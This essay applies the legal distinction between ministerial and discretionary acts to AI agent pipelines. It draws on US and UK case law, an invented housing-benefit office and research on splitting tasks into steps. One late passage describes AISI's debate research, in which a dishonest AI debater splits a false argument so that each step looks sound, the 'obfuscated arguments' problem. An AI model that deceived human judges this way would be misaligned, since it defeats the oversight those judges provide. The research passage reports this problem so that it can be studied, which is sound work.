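# When a component of an AI agent pipeline makes a consequential decision

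## Pipelines, components and the two kinds of act

Organisations often build AI systems as chains of small steps. One step extracts the text from a scanned form, another removes duplicate records, another summarises a file, and each has a description that sounds clerical. Such a chain is a pipeline: it turns an input, such as an application, into an outcome, such as a grant or a refusal. Each step is a component, and a component may be a call to a language model, a piece of ordinary code, a tool such as a search engine, or a person. A component makes a consequential decision when its instruction leaves a choice open and that choice changes an outcome of weight for someone. (Legislatures define the phrase in their own ways.)

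A step's name often does not show whether the step makes a consequential decision. Lawyers have long faced the same difficulty with human officials, and they distinguish ministerial acts from discretionary ones. An act is ministerial if a rule or instruction fixes its result once the facts are established, and discretionary if the rule permits more than one result, so that the official has to choose. Software holds no public office and nobody can sue it, so when applied to pipelines the distinction only describes how tightly an instruction fixes a result.

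### Fixed workflows and agents

In the simplest pipelines, a designer sets the order of the steps in advance. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) gives contract drafting as an example: one component selects a template, the next adapts the clauses, another checks compliance, and the last assesses risk. The paper calls each component an agent, which is a common but loose use of the word, since none of them decides what happens next.

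A stricter usage comes from Anthropic's December 2024 engineering post *Building effective agents*. It defines a workflow as a system in which models and tools run along "predefined code paths", and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process and picks its own tools. The simplest workflow in the post is prompt chaining, where each model call works on the output of the previous call and a programmer can put an automatic check between any two steps. Anthropic recommends splitting a task this way to improve accuracy, because each call then has an easier job, though the whole task takes longer. This doesn't imply that the smaller jobs need less judgement.

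An agent is an AI system that chooses its own next steps and tools to pursue a goal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks, users often state the goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans and reasons in repeated rounds, using tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents, unlike earlier generative models, can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. A step an agent takes may therefore alter a record or send a letter, whereas an older system would only have produced text for somebody to read.

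An auditor can read a workflow's sequence of steps before the first case arrives, but an agent's sequence exists only once the agent has run. That sequence may also differ from case to case. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where a designer cannot predict the number of steps.

Many systems also contain an orchestrator, the component that splits the task, assigns the parts and decides what each part sees. Orchestrators vary in how much they decide. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers some that revise the path midway in response to feedback and others that create a new worker for each subtask instead of drawing on a fixed pool. Their control over information is easier to overlook. *A Vision for a Logic-Based Workflow Formulation Framework* (2026) describes an orchestrator that chooses which component to call and what materials each call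 receives. It plans from a structured summary of which items are present, missing or requested, and does not need the full data. An orchestrator built like this could keep a document from a component without having read it.

### An invented housing-benefit office

The office described here is invented. It handles 10,000 applications a year from people who want help with their rent, and every application goes through the same seven components in the same order:

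1. A text extractor turns scanned forms, payslips and tenancy agreements into machine-readable text.
2. A duplicate detector looks for records that repeat one another and removes the repeats.
3. A summariser condenses the file into a short account of the case.
4. A rule retriever searches the regulations and the office's guidance for the provisions that bear on the case.
5. An income calculator works out the applicant's income and compares it with a fixed threshold.
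6. A recommender proposes a grant or a refusal.
7. A caseworker, the only person in the chain, approves the result.

By the definitions above, this is a workflow, not an agent, because the office's designers fixed the route. The fixed route does not determine how much judgement each component exercises.

### Ministerial and discretionary acts

*Section 15369* of the California Code of Regulations gives car registrations, dog licences and marriage licences as standard examples of ministerial acts. The official "merely applies the law to the facts as presented", using fixed standards or objective measurements. A couple who meet the conditions get their marriage licence whatever the clerk thinks of the match. The same applies when a court clerk enters an order or a citation in the court's books. In *Connell v. Tooele City* (1977), the Supreme Court of Utah treated entering a speeding citation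 and giving it a case number as ministerial. It quoted the torts scholar William Prosser, who wrote that an officer performing a ministerial duty has "no choice of his own", while discretionary acts require "personal deliberation, decision and judgment".

Licensing a taxi driver is an example of a discretionary act. Under the Department for Transport's *Statutory taxi and private hire vehicle standards*, a British licensing authority must make sure that each driver is a "fit and proper" person. The department suggests that officers ask whether they would let someone they care about travel alone with this driver at any time of day or night. The standard of proof is fixed at the balance of probabilities, and an officer who is evenly split should refuse. But two conscientious officers could both follow these rules and still reach different answers from the same file.

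Whether a task is ministerial depends on the rules for doing it, not on its name. A building permit is ministerial in California if the local ordinance limits the official to checking that the zoning allows the structure, that the structure meets the strength requirements of the building code, and that the applicant has paid the fee. If the ordinance also required the official to consider whether the building suits the neighbourhood, issuing the same permit would take judgement. In a pipeline, the counterpart of the ordinance is the component's instruction, which may be a prompt, a specification or code.

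The Californian phrase "facts as presented" needs care when applied to a pipeline. An official at a counter gets the facts from the applicant, but a component halfway down a pipeline gets them from an earlier component. What looks like rule-following at one step may therefore depend on a choice made at the step before.

### Choice and effect

People often confuse the question of whether a component has a choice with the question of whether that choice changes an outcome that matters to someone. When the component has no choice, the second question becomes how much depends on its output. The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways.

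| | Little depends on the output | An outcome of weight depends on the output |
|---|---|---|
| **No choice** | A clerk stamps the date of receipt on a spare copy | A program applies a fixed income rule to a benefit claim |
| **Choice** | An officer picks the wording of a covering letter | An officer judges whether a driver is fit and proper |

The fit-and-proper judgement is a consequential decision, and few people would mistake it for clerical work. A model that words the covering letter makes no consequential decision if none of the many acceptable phrasings would change what the recipient gets or does. The letter matters more as an example than it seems to, because language models vary their wording all the time and people can mistake that variation for a warning sign.

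People most often misread the combination of a fixed rule and a large effect. Some conclude that the step is harmless because it involves no judgement, while others see the harm and conclude that the algorithm made a decision. Both overlook whoever wrote the rule.

A real example is the Court of Appeal case *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), which concerned universal credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. A computer calculates each award from the earnings a claimant receives in each monthly assessment period. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, had assessment periods that began on the last day of each month, and her employer paid her on the last working day. When a month ended on a weekend, her pay arrived a day or two early and fell into a period that already contained the previous month's pay. Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer*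 describes the system as counting income twice in some months and not at all in others.

This did not even out because of the work allowance, the amount a parent in Johnson's position could earn before the department began to deduct 63% of the rest. With Johnson's pay of £472 a month and the £292 allowance that applied from April 2020, the deduction in an ordinary month is 0.63 × (472 − 292), or about £113, which makes £227 over two months. If both salaries land in one period, the deduction for that period is 0.63 × (944 − 292), or about £411, and the next period has none. The claimant is £184 worse off, which is 63% of the allowance that went unused in the empty month. The problem recurred several times a year, and the court thought it might affect 85,000 claimants.

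The program had made no error. The judges held that the regulation required this calculation, partly because its drafters had meant a computer to apply it, without an official deciding which pay belonged to which month. But the court found it irrational that the minister had not written an exception into the regulations. The government's barrister accepted that the result was arbitrary. The department argued that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting a single claim by hand would take about an hour and a half, but the judges did not accept that a fix had to be so disruptive. The government later amended the regulations so that officials could move a payment into a different assessment period.

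According to the judgment, the design papers contained no sign that anyone had raised this problem with the minister while the scheme was being developed. The effect may well have been an oversight in the early years, so it is a little generous to say that the author of the rule had decided on it then. It became a decision in the full sense when the department knew about the effect and declined to change the rule. The calculator had no choice to make at either stage.

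Well before the current wave of AI, the political scientists Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that system analysts and software designers had become the key actors in large agencies where computers had displaced front-line officials. Dedyaev (2026) points out in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that a front-line official could soften a rule in a single hard case, whereas softening a rule in code means redesigning the system. Dedyaev's starkest example is MiDAS, a Michigan system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people. It took one administrative decision to switch on, but nine years and a $20 million settlement to reverse.

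A step with no choice can also do harm when someone carries it out wrongly. In the Utah case, court staff had entered Mark Connell's speeding citation twice, under two case numbers. Connell paid the $15 fine, but the staff recorded the payment under only one number, and the court issued a warrant under the other. The police arrested Connell, who produced the receipt, and the clerk promised to fix the problem. The police then arrested Connell again, and this time getting out of jail took $20 in bail. Nobody had exercised discretion, since the task had one right result and the staff had simply made an error. Better record-keeping would have spared Connell, but it would not have helped Johnson, who needed a different rule.

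### What turns on the label

Whether a court calls an act ministerial can decide who pays for the harm. The Supreme Court of Utah reasoned that officials would be afraid to decide anything if they were personally liable for every misjudgement, so the law protects their discretionary acts. That reason does not apply to acts that involve no judgement, and the court let Connell's claim against the clerk and the deputy go ahead (the city kept its immunity). In Missouri, where judges have long defined "ministerial" as merely "clerical", the label also determines whether a court can use a writ of mandamus to order an official to perform a duty. In *State ex rel. Jayla Ruiz-Morales, John Kimani, and Valarie Johnson* (2023), workers at a state care centre escaped a suit over a patient's death because the court classed their tasks, even fastening a wheelchair harness, as discretionary.

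Although a clerk in Utah can be sued over an act because it is ministerial, a project in California is exempt from environmental review if it is ministerial. Under the California Code of Regulations, each public agency is generally best placed to decide which of its own acts are ministerial. Recent AI statutes mostly follow the Californian pattern, with lighter duties for systems that do narrow procedural work than for systems that influence decisions about people. An organisation that runs a pipeline under such a statute therefore has a reason to describe its components as clerical. The housing-benefit office would have that reason for everything that happens before a file reaches the caseworker.

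## How courts tell a ministerial act from a discretionary one

American judges have distinguished ministerial from discretionary acts since at least 1803. They use the distinction to decide unrelated questions, such as whether a court can order an official to act, whether an injured person can claim damages, or whether a building project needs an environmental review. The definitions are worded similarly across these fields, but close cases come out differently, largely because the label has a different effect in each.

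### Orders compelling an official to act

Courts first used the distinction to decide whether to issue a writ of mandamus. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), William Marbury sought his commission as a justice of the peace, which President John Adams had signed but nobody had delivered before Adams left office. The next Secretary of State, James Madison, withheld it. Chief Justice John Marshall separated the choice of whom to appoint from the duty to deliver the commission. The choice was political, and no court could review it. Once the President had signed, though, the law left the Secretary nothing to decide, so a court with jurisdiction could order delivery. Marbury still lost, because the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give it the power to hear such a case at first instance.

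*Kendall v. United States* (1838) has the same structure. Congress had told the Solicitor of the Treasury to work out what the government owed a firm of mail contractors, and the Postmaster General to credit the firm with that amount. The Postmaster General credited only part of it. Working out the sum may have taken much judgement, but the Solicitor had already exercised it. The Supreme Court called the crediting "a precise, definite act, purely ministerial".

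The best-known definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *State of Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867). Mississippi asked the Court to stop President Andrew Johnson from carrying out the Reconstruction Acts, which put ten Southern states under military command. Its lawyers argued that a President has no discretion when executing an act of Congress, so the duty is ministerial. Chief Justice Chase replied that they had confused "ministerial" with "executive". In a ministerial duty, he wrote, "nothing is left to discretion", and the law imposes "a simple, definite duty, arising under conditions admitted or proved to exist". The Reconstruction Acts required the President to put an army officer in charge of each district and to supply enough troops, but they did not specify which officer or how many troops would be enough.

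An instruction can therefore be mandatory and still leave a great deal to the discretion of whoever carries it out. If the summariser in the housing-benefit office is told to "summarise this file", it has to produce a summary, but it also has to choose what to include.

Under Chase's phrase "admitted or proved to exist," somebody must also have settled the facts before the duty begins. In a case from its October 1899 term, the U.S. Supreme Court approved an order making the Treasurer pay the difference between 3.65% and 6% interest on certain certificates. The claimant's right to the money was already admitted, so only payment remained. In the housing-benefit office, nobody has admitted or proved the figures the income calculator uses, because they come from the text extractor's reading of a scanned payslip.

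### The two questions in *Berkovitz*

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims based on a "discretionary function or duty". In *Berkovitz by Berkovitz v. U.S.* (1988), Justice Thurgood Marshall explained for a unanimous Supreme Court how to apply the exclusion. In May 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz swallowed a dose of Orimune, an oral polio vaccine. The baby developed severe polio within a month and was left almost completely paralyzed and unable to breathe without a respirator. The family sued over the federal decisions to license the vaccine and, later, to release the lot that dose came from.

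The Court rejected the government's argument that the exclusion covered everything a regulatory agency does, and asked two questions about each act. The first is whether the act was "a matter of choice for the acting employee". If a statute, regulation or policy prescribes what to do, the employee has "no rightful option" except to comply, and the exclusion does not apply. If the employee had a choice, the second question is whether that choice was a judgement of public policy. Congress meant to protect such judgements because it did not want judges to second-guess social, economic and political decisions through damages suits.

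The word "rightful" excludes disobedience. An employee who ignores a rule is not exercising discretion. Likewise, a language model that disregards its prompt has malfunctioned, and its ability to do so is no evidence that the prompt leaves it a choice.

The Berkovitz family's complaint was vague enough that the Court had to consider several versions of it:

| What the family may have meant | Did the officials have a choice? | Result |
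|---|---|---|
| They licensed Orimune without receiving the required test data | No, the data were a precondition | The exclusion does not bar the claim |
| They licensed it without deciding whether it met the safety standards, or after deciding that it did not | No | The exclusion does not bar the claim |
| They decided that it met the standards and were wrong | Unclear | The trial court must find out |
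| They knowingly released a lot that failed, against an agency policy of blocking such lots | No, if the family could prove the policy | The exclusion does not bar the claim |

The unclear case is the most useful one for classifying components. One of the safety standards concerned neurovirulence, the vaccine's capacity to damage the nervous system. Testers injected the vaccine into monkeys, and it passed if a specified number survived and a "comparative analysis" showed that it was no more harmful than a reference vaccine. The family said that officials were applying objective scientific standards, while the government said that they were exercising considerable policy judgement. The Court found the regulations "particularly abstruse" and had no evidence of how the agency applied them, so it left the question open. A component that "checks whether the applicant meets the rule" may raise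 the same uncertainty, and somebody has to look at how it does the checking, because its description won't settle the question.

The claim about the vaccine lot shows that an organisation can remove discretion from its own staff. The regulations allowed the agency to examine lots but did not require it to, and nobody could sue over how it used that freedom. But if the agency had then adopted a firm policy of testing every lot and blocking the failures, an official who released a bad one had no discretion to do so. In a pipeline, an internal guideline or a tighter prompt can remove a component's discretion in the same way, even where the law allows it.

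The policy question does not transfer so easily. It exists because courts and governments have separate roles, and a duplicate detector has no such role to protect. It is also very different from asking whether a choice did harm. In the examples in *Berkovitz*, the Coast Guard makes a policy judgement when it decides whether to run a lighthouse but not when it carelessly lets the light go out, though ships may run aground in either case. For a component, the more useful second question is whether the choice changes an important outcome for someone.

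### Planning, operations and *Gaubert*

If only policy judgements get protection, a court might look for them near the top of an organisation and treat the work lower down as mere execution. A federal appeals court took that approach in a dispute about a failed Texas savings and loan association. When the U.S. Department of Justice urged the Supreme Court to review the case, it quoted the appeals court as relying on a "principled distinction between policy decisions and operational actions".

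Justice White's opinion in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) rejected the distinction. Thomas Gaubert had been the association's chairman and largest shareholder. Federal regulators, worried about his other dealings, got him to withdraw from management and put up $25 million of property as security for a personal guarantee. They later threatened to close the association unless its directors resigned, and recommended the replacements. They also advised it on hiring a consultant, putting subsidiaries into bankruptcy and settling salary disputes. The new directors soon announced that the association's debts substantially exceeded its assets, and Gaubert sued for $100 million.

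The Supreme Court rejected the claims about daily management, which the appeals court had allowed to proceed. Running a bank from day to day means repeatedly choosing among permissible courses, and White found nothing in the meaning of a discretionary act that limited it to planning. Protection depends on the nature of the conduct, not the status of the person. If routine or frequent decisions lost their protection, regulators would face suits over many of the judgements they make in ordinary supervision.

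This part of *Gaubert* applies to pipelines almost unchanged. The duplicate detector in the housing-benefit office is the second of seven components, runs well before anyone considers whether the applicant should get money, and does so 10,000 times a year. Neither its position nor its frequency of use helps establish whether its instruction leaves it a choice.

White also made the policy requirement easier for the government to meet. When a regulation gives an employee discretion, courts must presume that the employee's choices rest on the policies behind the regulation. They look at whether the choices are "susceptible to policy analysis", not at what the employee was thinking. The opinion gives two examples that fall outside the protection for different reasons. Driving a car on official business takes constant judgement, but a collision has nothing to do with regulatory policy. In some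 decisions that rest on mathematical calculations, the employee may have no choice in how to carry out the calculation.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought the decision-maker's level was often relevant. In his example, a dock foreman who decides to pack bags of fertiliser tightly would not be protected, even if he had carefully weighed cost against safety, because weighing them is the Secretary of Agriculture's job and not his. A similar concern arises in software. A designer who writes a vague prompt gives the component a choice that quite possibly nobody in the organisation decided it should have. That is a reason to ask who authorised the choice, but a lack of authorisation does not reduce the component's discretion.

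### Whether driving a nail takes discretion

An old objection to the whole distinction is that almost every official act involves some discretion. In *Ham v. County of Los Angeles* (1920), the California Court of Appeal considered the death of George Ira Ham, a passenger in a car that went off a bridge partly washed out by floodwater. The jury found that the county supervisors had known about the damage, and the evidence showed that they had been on notice for about a month. Some authorities excused an official who had any discretion over whether or how to perform a duty. Justice Sloane replied that one could hardly conceive of an official act without some discretion in how to perform it, "even if it involved only the driving of a nail".

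Taken literally, the remark leaves no ministerial acts. Sloane's solution was to separate the requirement to do something from the manner of doing it. A duty is ministerial to the extent that the law "unqualifiedly requires the doing of a certain thing", even if the official may choose how. The court applied this to the bridge. The supervisors had discretion over the repairs, which would have cost about $1,400, because they could choose the method, wait for better weather, or replace the bridge with a stronger one. But Sloane could see no theory that would excuse officials from putting up a barrier or warning lights in the meantime. (The trial judge had excluded the evidence on that point, so the court did not have to decide it.)

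This works for nails and barriers, where any competent way of doing the job will serve, but much less well where how the job is done matters most. If the law or the office requires a summary of every file without qualification, the duty to summarise is ministerial by Sloane's test. Yet one acceptable summary may mention that an applicant's hours are about to be cut and another may leave it out. An auditor who considered only whether the component had to produce a summary would miss the choice of what to include, which is the only choice worth examining.

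Later California judges quoted the nail remark but answered it differently, by asking what the distinction is for. In *Ne Casek v. City of Los Angeles* (Kaus, 1965), two suspects who were handcuffed together escaped from the police and knocked over a pedestrian. Since "no mechanical separation" of official acts was possible, the court looked to the purpose of immunity, which was to keep fear of lawsuits from weakening officials' zeal. Officers who had to pay for damage done by escaping suspects might start using too much force. The court therefore held the officers immune. It said the result would be the same if they had merely applied the restraints clumsily, although it conceded that careless execution was the more ministerial part of the work.

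Three years later, in *Johnson v. State of California*, Tobriner (1968) used the same method and reached the opposite result. The state's Youth Authority had placed a 16-year-old with a foster mother, Ina Mae Johnson, and five days later the youth assaulted her. Johnson alleged that the state knew of the youth's homicidal tendencies and had not warned her. The state replied that its parole agent had to use professional judgement about which parts of the youth's records to disclose.

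Tobriner declined to enter what the opinion calls a "semantic thicket". One could equally fairly describe the agent as selecting, from a large body of information, what would help the foster parents without endangering the parole, or as having a plain duty to warn of foreseeable danger. To choose between these descriptions, the court asked why immunity exists. By then California law generally made public bodies pay for their employees' good-faith mistakes, so the worry that liability would dampen employees' zeal carried little weight. The remaining reason was to keep judges out of basic policy decisions that the law gives to other branches of government. The decision to parole the youth was of that kind, but the court placed the later decision about what to tell the family on "the lowest, ministerial rung of official action".

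The agent's task closely resembles what a summariser does with a case file. The court called the task ministerial because it found that the judgement involved did not deserve immunity. Treating every example of ministerial work in tort opinions as work without choices would therefore be a serious mistake. *Elton v. County of Orange*, a later Californian case, explains that a literal reading of "discretion" would have given public employees immunity for everything they did. So courts had to call some acts of judgement ministerial.

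Close cases are still hard when courts ask about the purpose of the distinction, as the different results for the police officers and the parole agent show, but purpose is a better thing to argue about than the meaning of a word. For a pipeline, the purpose of the distinction is to find choices that affect people, so tiny variations in how a nail goes in or a covering letter is worded can be set aside if they make no difference to anyone.

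### Policy reasons that nobody had in mind

*Johnson* and *Gaubert* also differ on what the government must show. The California court required the state to show that its employee had actually weighed risks against advantages, and held it irrelevant that the employee normally did discretionary work. Under the federal test, the choice need only be open to policy analysis, so the government may win without showing that anyone did the analysis.

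In *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government*, law professor Gregory Sisk (2025) argues that lower federal courts have taken the phrase out of context and now accept reasons that lawyers invent after the event. His leading example involves a 370-pound mountain goat in Olympic National Park, Washington. Park staff had discussed its aggression towards hikers for four years, and a senior wildlife official had warned in writing that somebody might get hurt. In 2010 the goat gored Robert Boardman and stood over him, keeping help away, until he bled to death.

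When the family sued, park officials submitted a declaration describing the mountain goat as an "iconic animal" that attracted visitors. But the park's own manual classed the goats as an exotic species, subject to control "up to and including eradication", particularly if they endangered the public. The trial court still dismissed the suit, and in 2015 the appeals court upheld the dismissal because the decision "need not be actually grounded in policy considerations". One judge joined the result because precedent required it, but wrote that this area of law had "gone off the rails".

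Sisk reports that the government won 69 of 78 cases under this approach, or about 88%. That figure alone doesn't show how many wins rested on policy reasons that officials never considered, since some of the cases presumably involved genuine policy decisions. Sisk's textual argument is stronger. The statute excludes claims "based upon" a discretionary function, which most naturally means that an actual judgement caused the harm. If officials made no policy decision, a judge has none to protect. The best defence of the federal test is that it spares courts from trying to reconstruct what officials were thinking.

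The two approaches suit different questions about a component. To find out whether an instruction leaves a choice, one should look at the outputs it permits, as the federal test looks at the nature of the act. A language model may settle on one of several permissible summaries without anything that deserves to be called deliberation, and the result still affects the applicant. Sisk's objection applies fully to the question of whether a choice was justified. If someone later writes a plausible reason for leaving out a payslip, that is not evidence that the reason played any part in the omission.

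### Mixed approvals and divided projects

Courts in damages cases usually examine one act by one official. California's environmental law, which exempts ministerial projects from review, applies to approvals that combine many acts, so it is the closest legal model for a pipeline. The state's guidelines, part of the California Code of Regulations, define a discretionary project as one that requires "judgment or deliberation" and a ministerial one as involving "little or no personal judgment" about the "wisdom or manner" of carrying it out. The guidelines therefore count a choice about manner as discretion, unlike Sloane in *Ham*, but because they allow a ministerial project to involve a little judgment, driving a nail could still be ministerial.

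In *Protecting Our Water and Environmental etc. v. County of Stanislaus*, Corrigan (2020) applied these definitions to permits for water wells. The county treated every ordinary well permit as ministerial. One state standard it applied required an "adequate horizontal distance" between a well and any source of contamination. The suggested distances were 50 feet from a sewer line, 100 from a watertight septic tank and 150 from a cesspool, but the standard stated that no set distance suited all conditions and allowed officials to demand more or accept less.

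The county argued that this was one flexible standard in a large and mostly rigid scheme, and that a little judgement should not put the whole permit on a "hair trigger" for review. The Supreme Court of California replied that, under the guidelines, if an approval contains both ministerial and discretionary elements, "the project will be deemed to be discretionary". It also cited an earlier ruling that any doubt should be resolved the same way. The court gave no special deference to the county's reading of the standard, because the county had borrowed the standard from the state rather than written it.

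This strict rule has two limits. First, the discretion has to concern the environment. In a case that Corrigan discusses, a city could review a building's appearance but had no power over its environmental effects, so the design review did not count as discretion under the rule. Second, the discretion has to arise in the particular case. If there is no source of contamination near a proposed well, nobody has to judge what distance is adequate, and the permit may be ministerial. The court therefore rejected the county's blanket classification of the permits as ministerial, but it also overturned the lower court's ruling that every such permit was discretionary. The county could classify individual permits as ministerial and keep a record to support this.

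The same reasoning would apply to the duplicate detector as to the well permits. Removing one of two records that match in every character takes no judgement. But when two payslips show the same employer and amount with dates a week apart, the detector has to treat them as either a repeat or two payments, and the applicant's calculated income may depend on which. An office that labelled the detector "clerical" because most of its cases are easy would make the same mistake as the county.

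*Friends of Westwood v. City of Los Angeles* (1987), which Corrigan also describes, involved a similar choice about what to count as one thing. Building permits are normally ministerial, but the court held that the permit for this large development was discretionary. The city could demand changes to protect traffic and street access, and could exempt the project from some city standards. It had also treated a single proposed tower as two structures so that the plans would meet the density limits. Those limits were numerical, but the city had to use judgement to decide what to measure.

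Section 15378 of the guidelines defines a project as "the whole of an action", so an agency cannot weaken the rule on mixed approvals by putting the discretionary element into a small permit and reviewing only that. The project is the activity that the agencies are approving, however many approvals it needs. The Supreme Court of California explained in *Bozung v. Local Agency Formation Commission* (1975) that an agency could otherwise chop a large project into little ones, each with a minimal effect, whose combined effect might be disastrous.

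In the housing-benefit office, the whole action is granting or refusing help with the rent, and the seven components are parts of it. Describing each part as minor does not make the refusal minor. (The EU has its own rule for split architectures, which are systems divided into several AI components that each look minor.) The Californian rules classify the whole action but do not identify the part where the judgement happened, which an organisation also needs to know if it wants to fix a bad pipeline.

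### Who gains from the label

The effect of the word "ministerial" changes from one field to another, and so does the party that wants it:

| Setting | Effect of calling the act ministerial | Who usually argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandamus | A court can order the official to act | The person who wants the act done |
| Damages | The official or the government loses immunity | The injured person |
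| Californian environmental review | The project escapes review | The agency or the developer |
| AI regulation, where the usual word is "procedural" | The system attracts lighter duties | The organisation that supplies or runs it |

Public bodies argue for the classification that suits them. In *Berkovitz*, the federal government argued that comparing a vaccine's effects on monkeys took considerable policy judgement. Stanislaus County argued that deciding how far a well should be from a cesspool took hardly any. Both may have been sincere, but each position would have freed the party from a burden.

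What matters most for AI is that the same description has opposite effects in damages law and regulation. Kaus quotes an 1899 ruling that an officer with a "set task" must pay for omitting it or doing it badly, whereas an AI operator gains lighter regulatory duties from that description. A few statutes also restrict the automation of discretionary decisions, which gives operators another reason to prefer the procedural description. An operator may want to call a component procedural when answering a regulator and an exercise of judgement when answering an injured applicant. The law permits this to some extent because the two fields use different tests, but the factual claims ought to match. If the duplicate detector really has one right result for every pair of records, a wrong deletion is an error, and the office cannot defend it as a reasonable judgement.

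The reversal also means that a classification from one field cannot be applied directly to another. California's courts do, however, consistently resolve doubt against the party that wants to escape a duty. In damages cases they start from liability and make the government justify immunity, and in environmental cases they resolve doubt in favour of review. The federal presumption in *Gaubert* does the opposite, and Sisk's goat case shows where that can lead. For components that affect people's homes or income, the Californian approach seems better.

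Six questions from these cases can be put to a component as readily as to an official:

1. Does the instruction fix the result, or does it only require the component to produce one?
2. Who established the facts that the component starts from, and did that step involve a choice?
3. If the instruction leaves only the manner open, could a different manner change what happens to the person concerned?
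4. Does the open part of the instruction come into play in every case, or only in some that someone can identify?
5. What larger action does the component belong to, and would the label change if the same work were done in one step?
6. Who gains if the component counts as ministerial, and what evidence has that party produced?

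## What happens to judgement when a task is split into steps

An officer who handled housing-benefit applications alone would read the forms, notice that two payslips looked alike, work out the income and think about anything odd in the file. In the invented office, seven components share that work. People who build and study such systems disagree about what happens to the officer's judgement, and each side is right about some tasks. Some think dividing the task removes the judgement, because each piece becomes small enough for a rule to settle. Others think the judgement moves, usually to somewhere less visible.

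### The case that splitting removes judgement

If every instruction in a chain permits exactly one output for each input, the application determines the first output, the first output determines the second, and so on down to the grant or refusal. A chain of only ministerial steps is therefore ministerial too, no matter how long it is or how much depends on it. This reasoning is valid, but there is dispute over how often its premise holds.

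Splitting a task into steps also has practical advantages. It is possible to write a full specification for "compare this figure with the threshold", but not for "decide whether this family should get help with the rent". An auditor can test the small step on a thousand cases with known answers, and when the chain goes wrong, the records of each step help show where. A human officer's judgement can't be checked in the same way, and the officer may not know why a particular file seemed doubtful. Two officers may also treat the same file differently, whereas a chain of fixed steps treats it the same way every time.

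Drexler (2019) made a related case for bounded components in AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Many researchers at the time feared that a single, very capable system with a broad goal would cause harm that nobody intended. Drexler instead proposed collections of AI services, each with a narrow task. In the report's example of engineering design, one component turns a conversation into an informal description of what the client wants, another turns that description into technical specifications, and others generate, simulate and score candidate designs. None has the task of changing itself or bringing about some state of the world. Engineers can also isolate faults more easily when the parts are separate.

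Drexler expected the objection that this structure is complicated, and replied that a single system would have to do the same things out of sight: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." This is a good reply, but it helps critics of the structure almost as much, because dividing the work among six components does not remove the requirements either. Someone still has to turn what the client wants into a specification, and the scoring component still has to respect constraints that Drexler describes as partly "tacit".

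In Drexler's report, people still make the strategic choices, picking from options that AI systems have prepared, each with its costs, benefits and risks. For biomedical research, Drexler notes that someone has to weigh competing proposals by their costs and benefits to people, and he calls for strong human oversight of such investments. His claim is that a good design gathers the judgement into a few visible steps and leaves the rest routine, which is more modest and more plausible than claiming that splitting a task abolishes judgement.

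*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the most precise version of the idea, as a method for training AI systems on tasks too large for any person to judge. A person (H) breaks a question into subquestions, copies of a model (X) answer them, and H combines the answers. The researchers then train X to imitate the combined system of H and the copies of X, which they write as Amplify^H(X), and repeat the process so that X can take on harder subquestions each time.

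They tried this on five toy problems, one of which involves a shuffle, σ, that sends each of 64 items to a new position. The question is where an item x ends up after many repetitions. To find where 2k shuffles take it, one asks where k shuffles take it, and then where k more take it from there:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

This equation holds for every shuffle and every item, so splitting the task loses nothing and leaves nothing to decide. The model learned the five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split each problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved examples.

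However, a hand-written algorithm rather than a person played the role of H, and Christiano and colleagues stated that their results did not bear on whether people can split messy real tasks.

### What the defenders left to people, and what came later

The paper's example of a realistic task is comparing two designs for a public transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Combining the answers "requires making value judgments", according to the paper, for instance about how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. The researchers had no outside measure of a good answer. The goal is implicit in how H chooses the subquestions and combines the answers, and the researchers hoped that X would learn it along with the task. If H never asked which groups of passengers each design would serve badly, the final answer would probably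 ignore them, even if every subanswer were correct.

The method also doesn't give auditors a record of how X reached an answer. The researchers use the division into subquestions only to train X and then discard it, and the trained X may solve the problem in a completely different way.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested the small steps themselves with human participants. An expert read a film review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then built a small tree of evidence, with quotations supporting subclaims and subclaims supporting the main claim, and a second expert added quotations as counter-evidence. Other participants each judged steps of the tree without seeing the rest of it. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

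The participants disagreed widely about the small steps, which shows that a small step can still need interpretation. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the ratings. The method gave the right verdict on 69% of 49 trees when the researchers chose its settings afterwards to suit the data, but accuracy fell as low as 55% with other settings. Guessing would have been right about half the time. The experiment was small and exploratory, and its judges were people, so it can't show how consistently a current language model would rate the same steps.

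In one analysis the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The judges saw quotations describing the characters as "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The full review mentioned that one of the characters had graduated from college, but no short quotation conveyed this, so the judges never learned it. More generally, according to Ought, a claim may look more than 60% likely given a quotation but less than 10% likely given the whole text.

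The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied debates in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and break their claims into simpler ones. A dishonest debater can split a false argument so that each step looks fine on its own, and finding the faulty step is far harder than producing the argument was. Researchers call this theoretical difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arises from how the debater chooses to split the argument.

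Drexler revisited the 2019 report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, and concluded that the abstract model had held up well but that the technology had surprised him. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one general technology, the large language model, could translate, summarise and write code, with extra training and prompts to focus it on particular tasks. He still thought that practical systems would combine many task-focused parts, but admitted that general agents looked easier to build than before.

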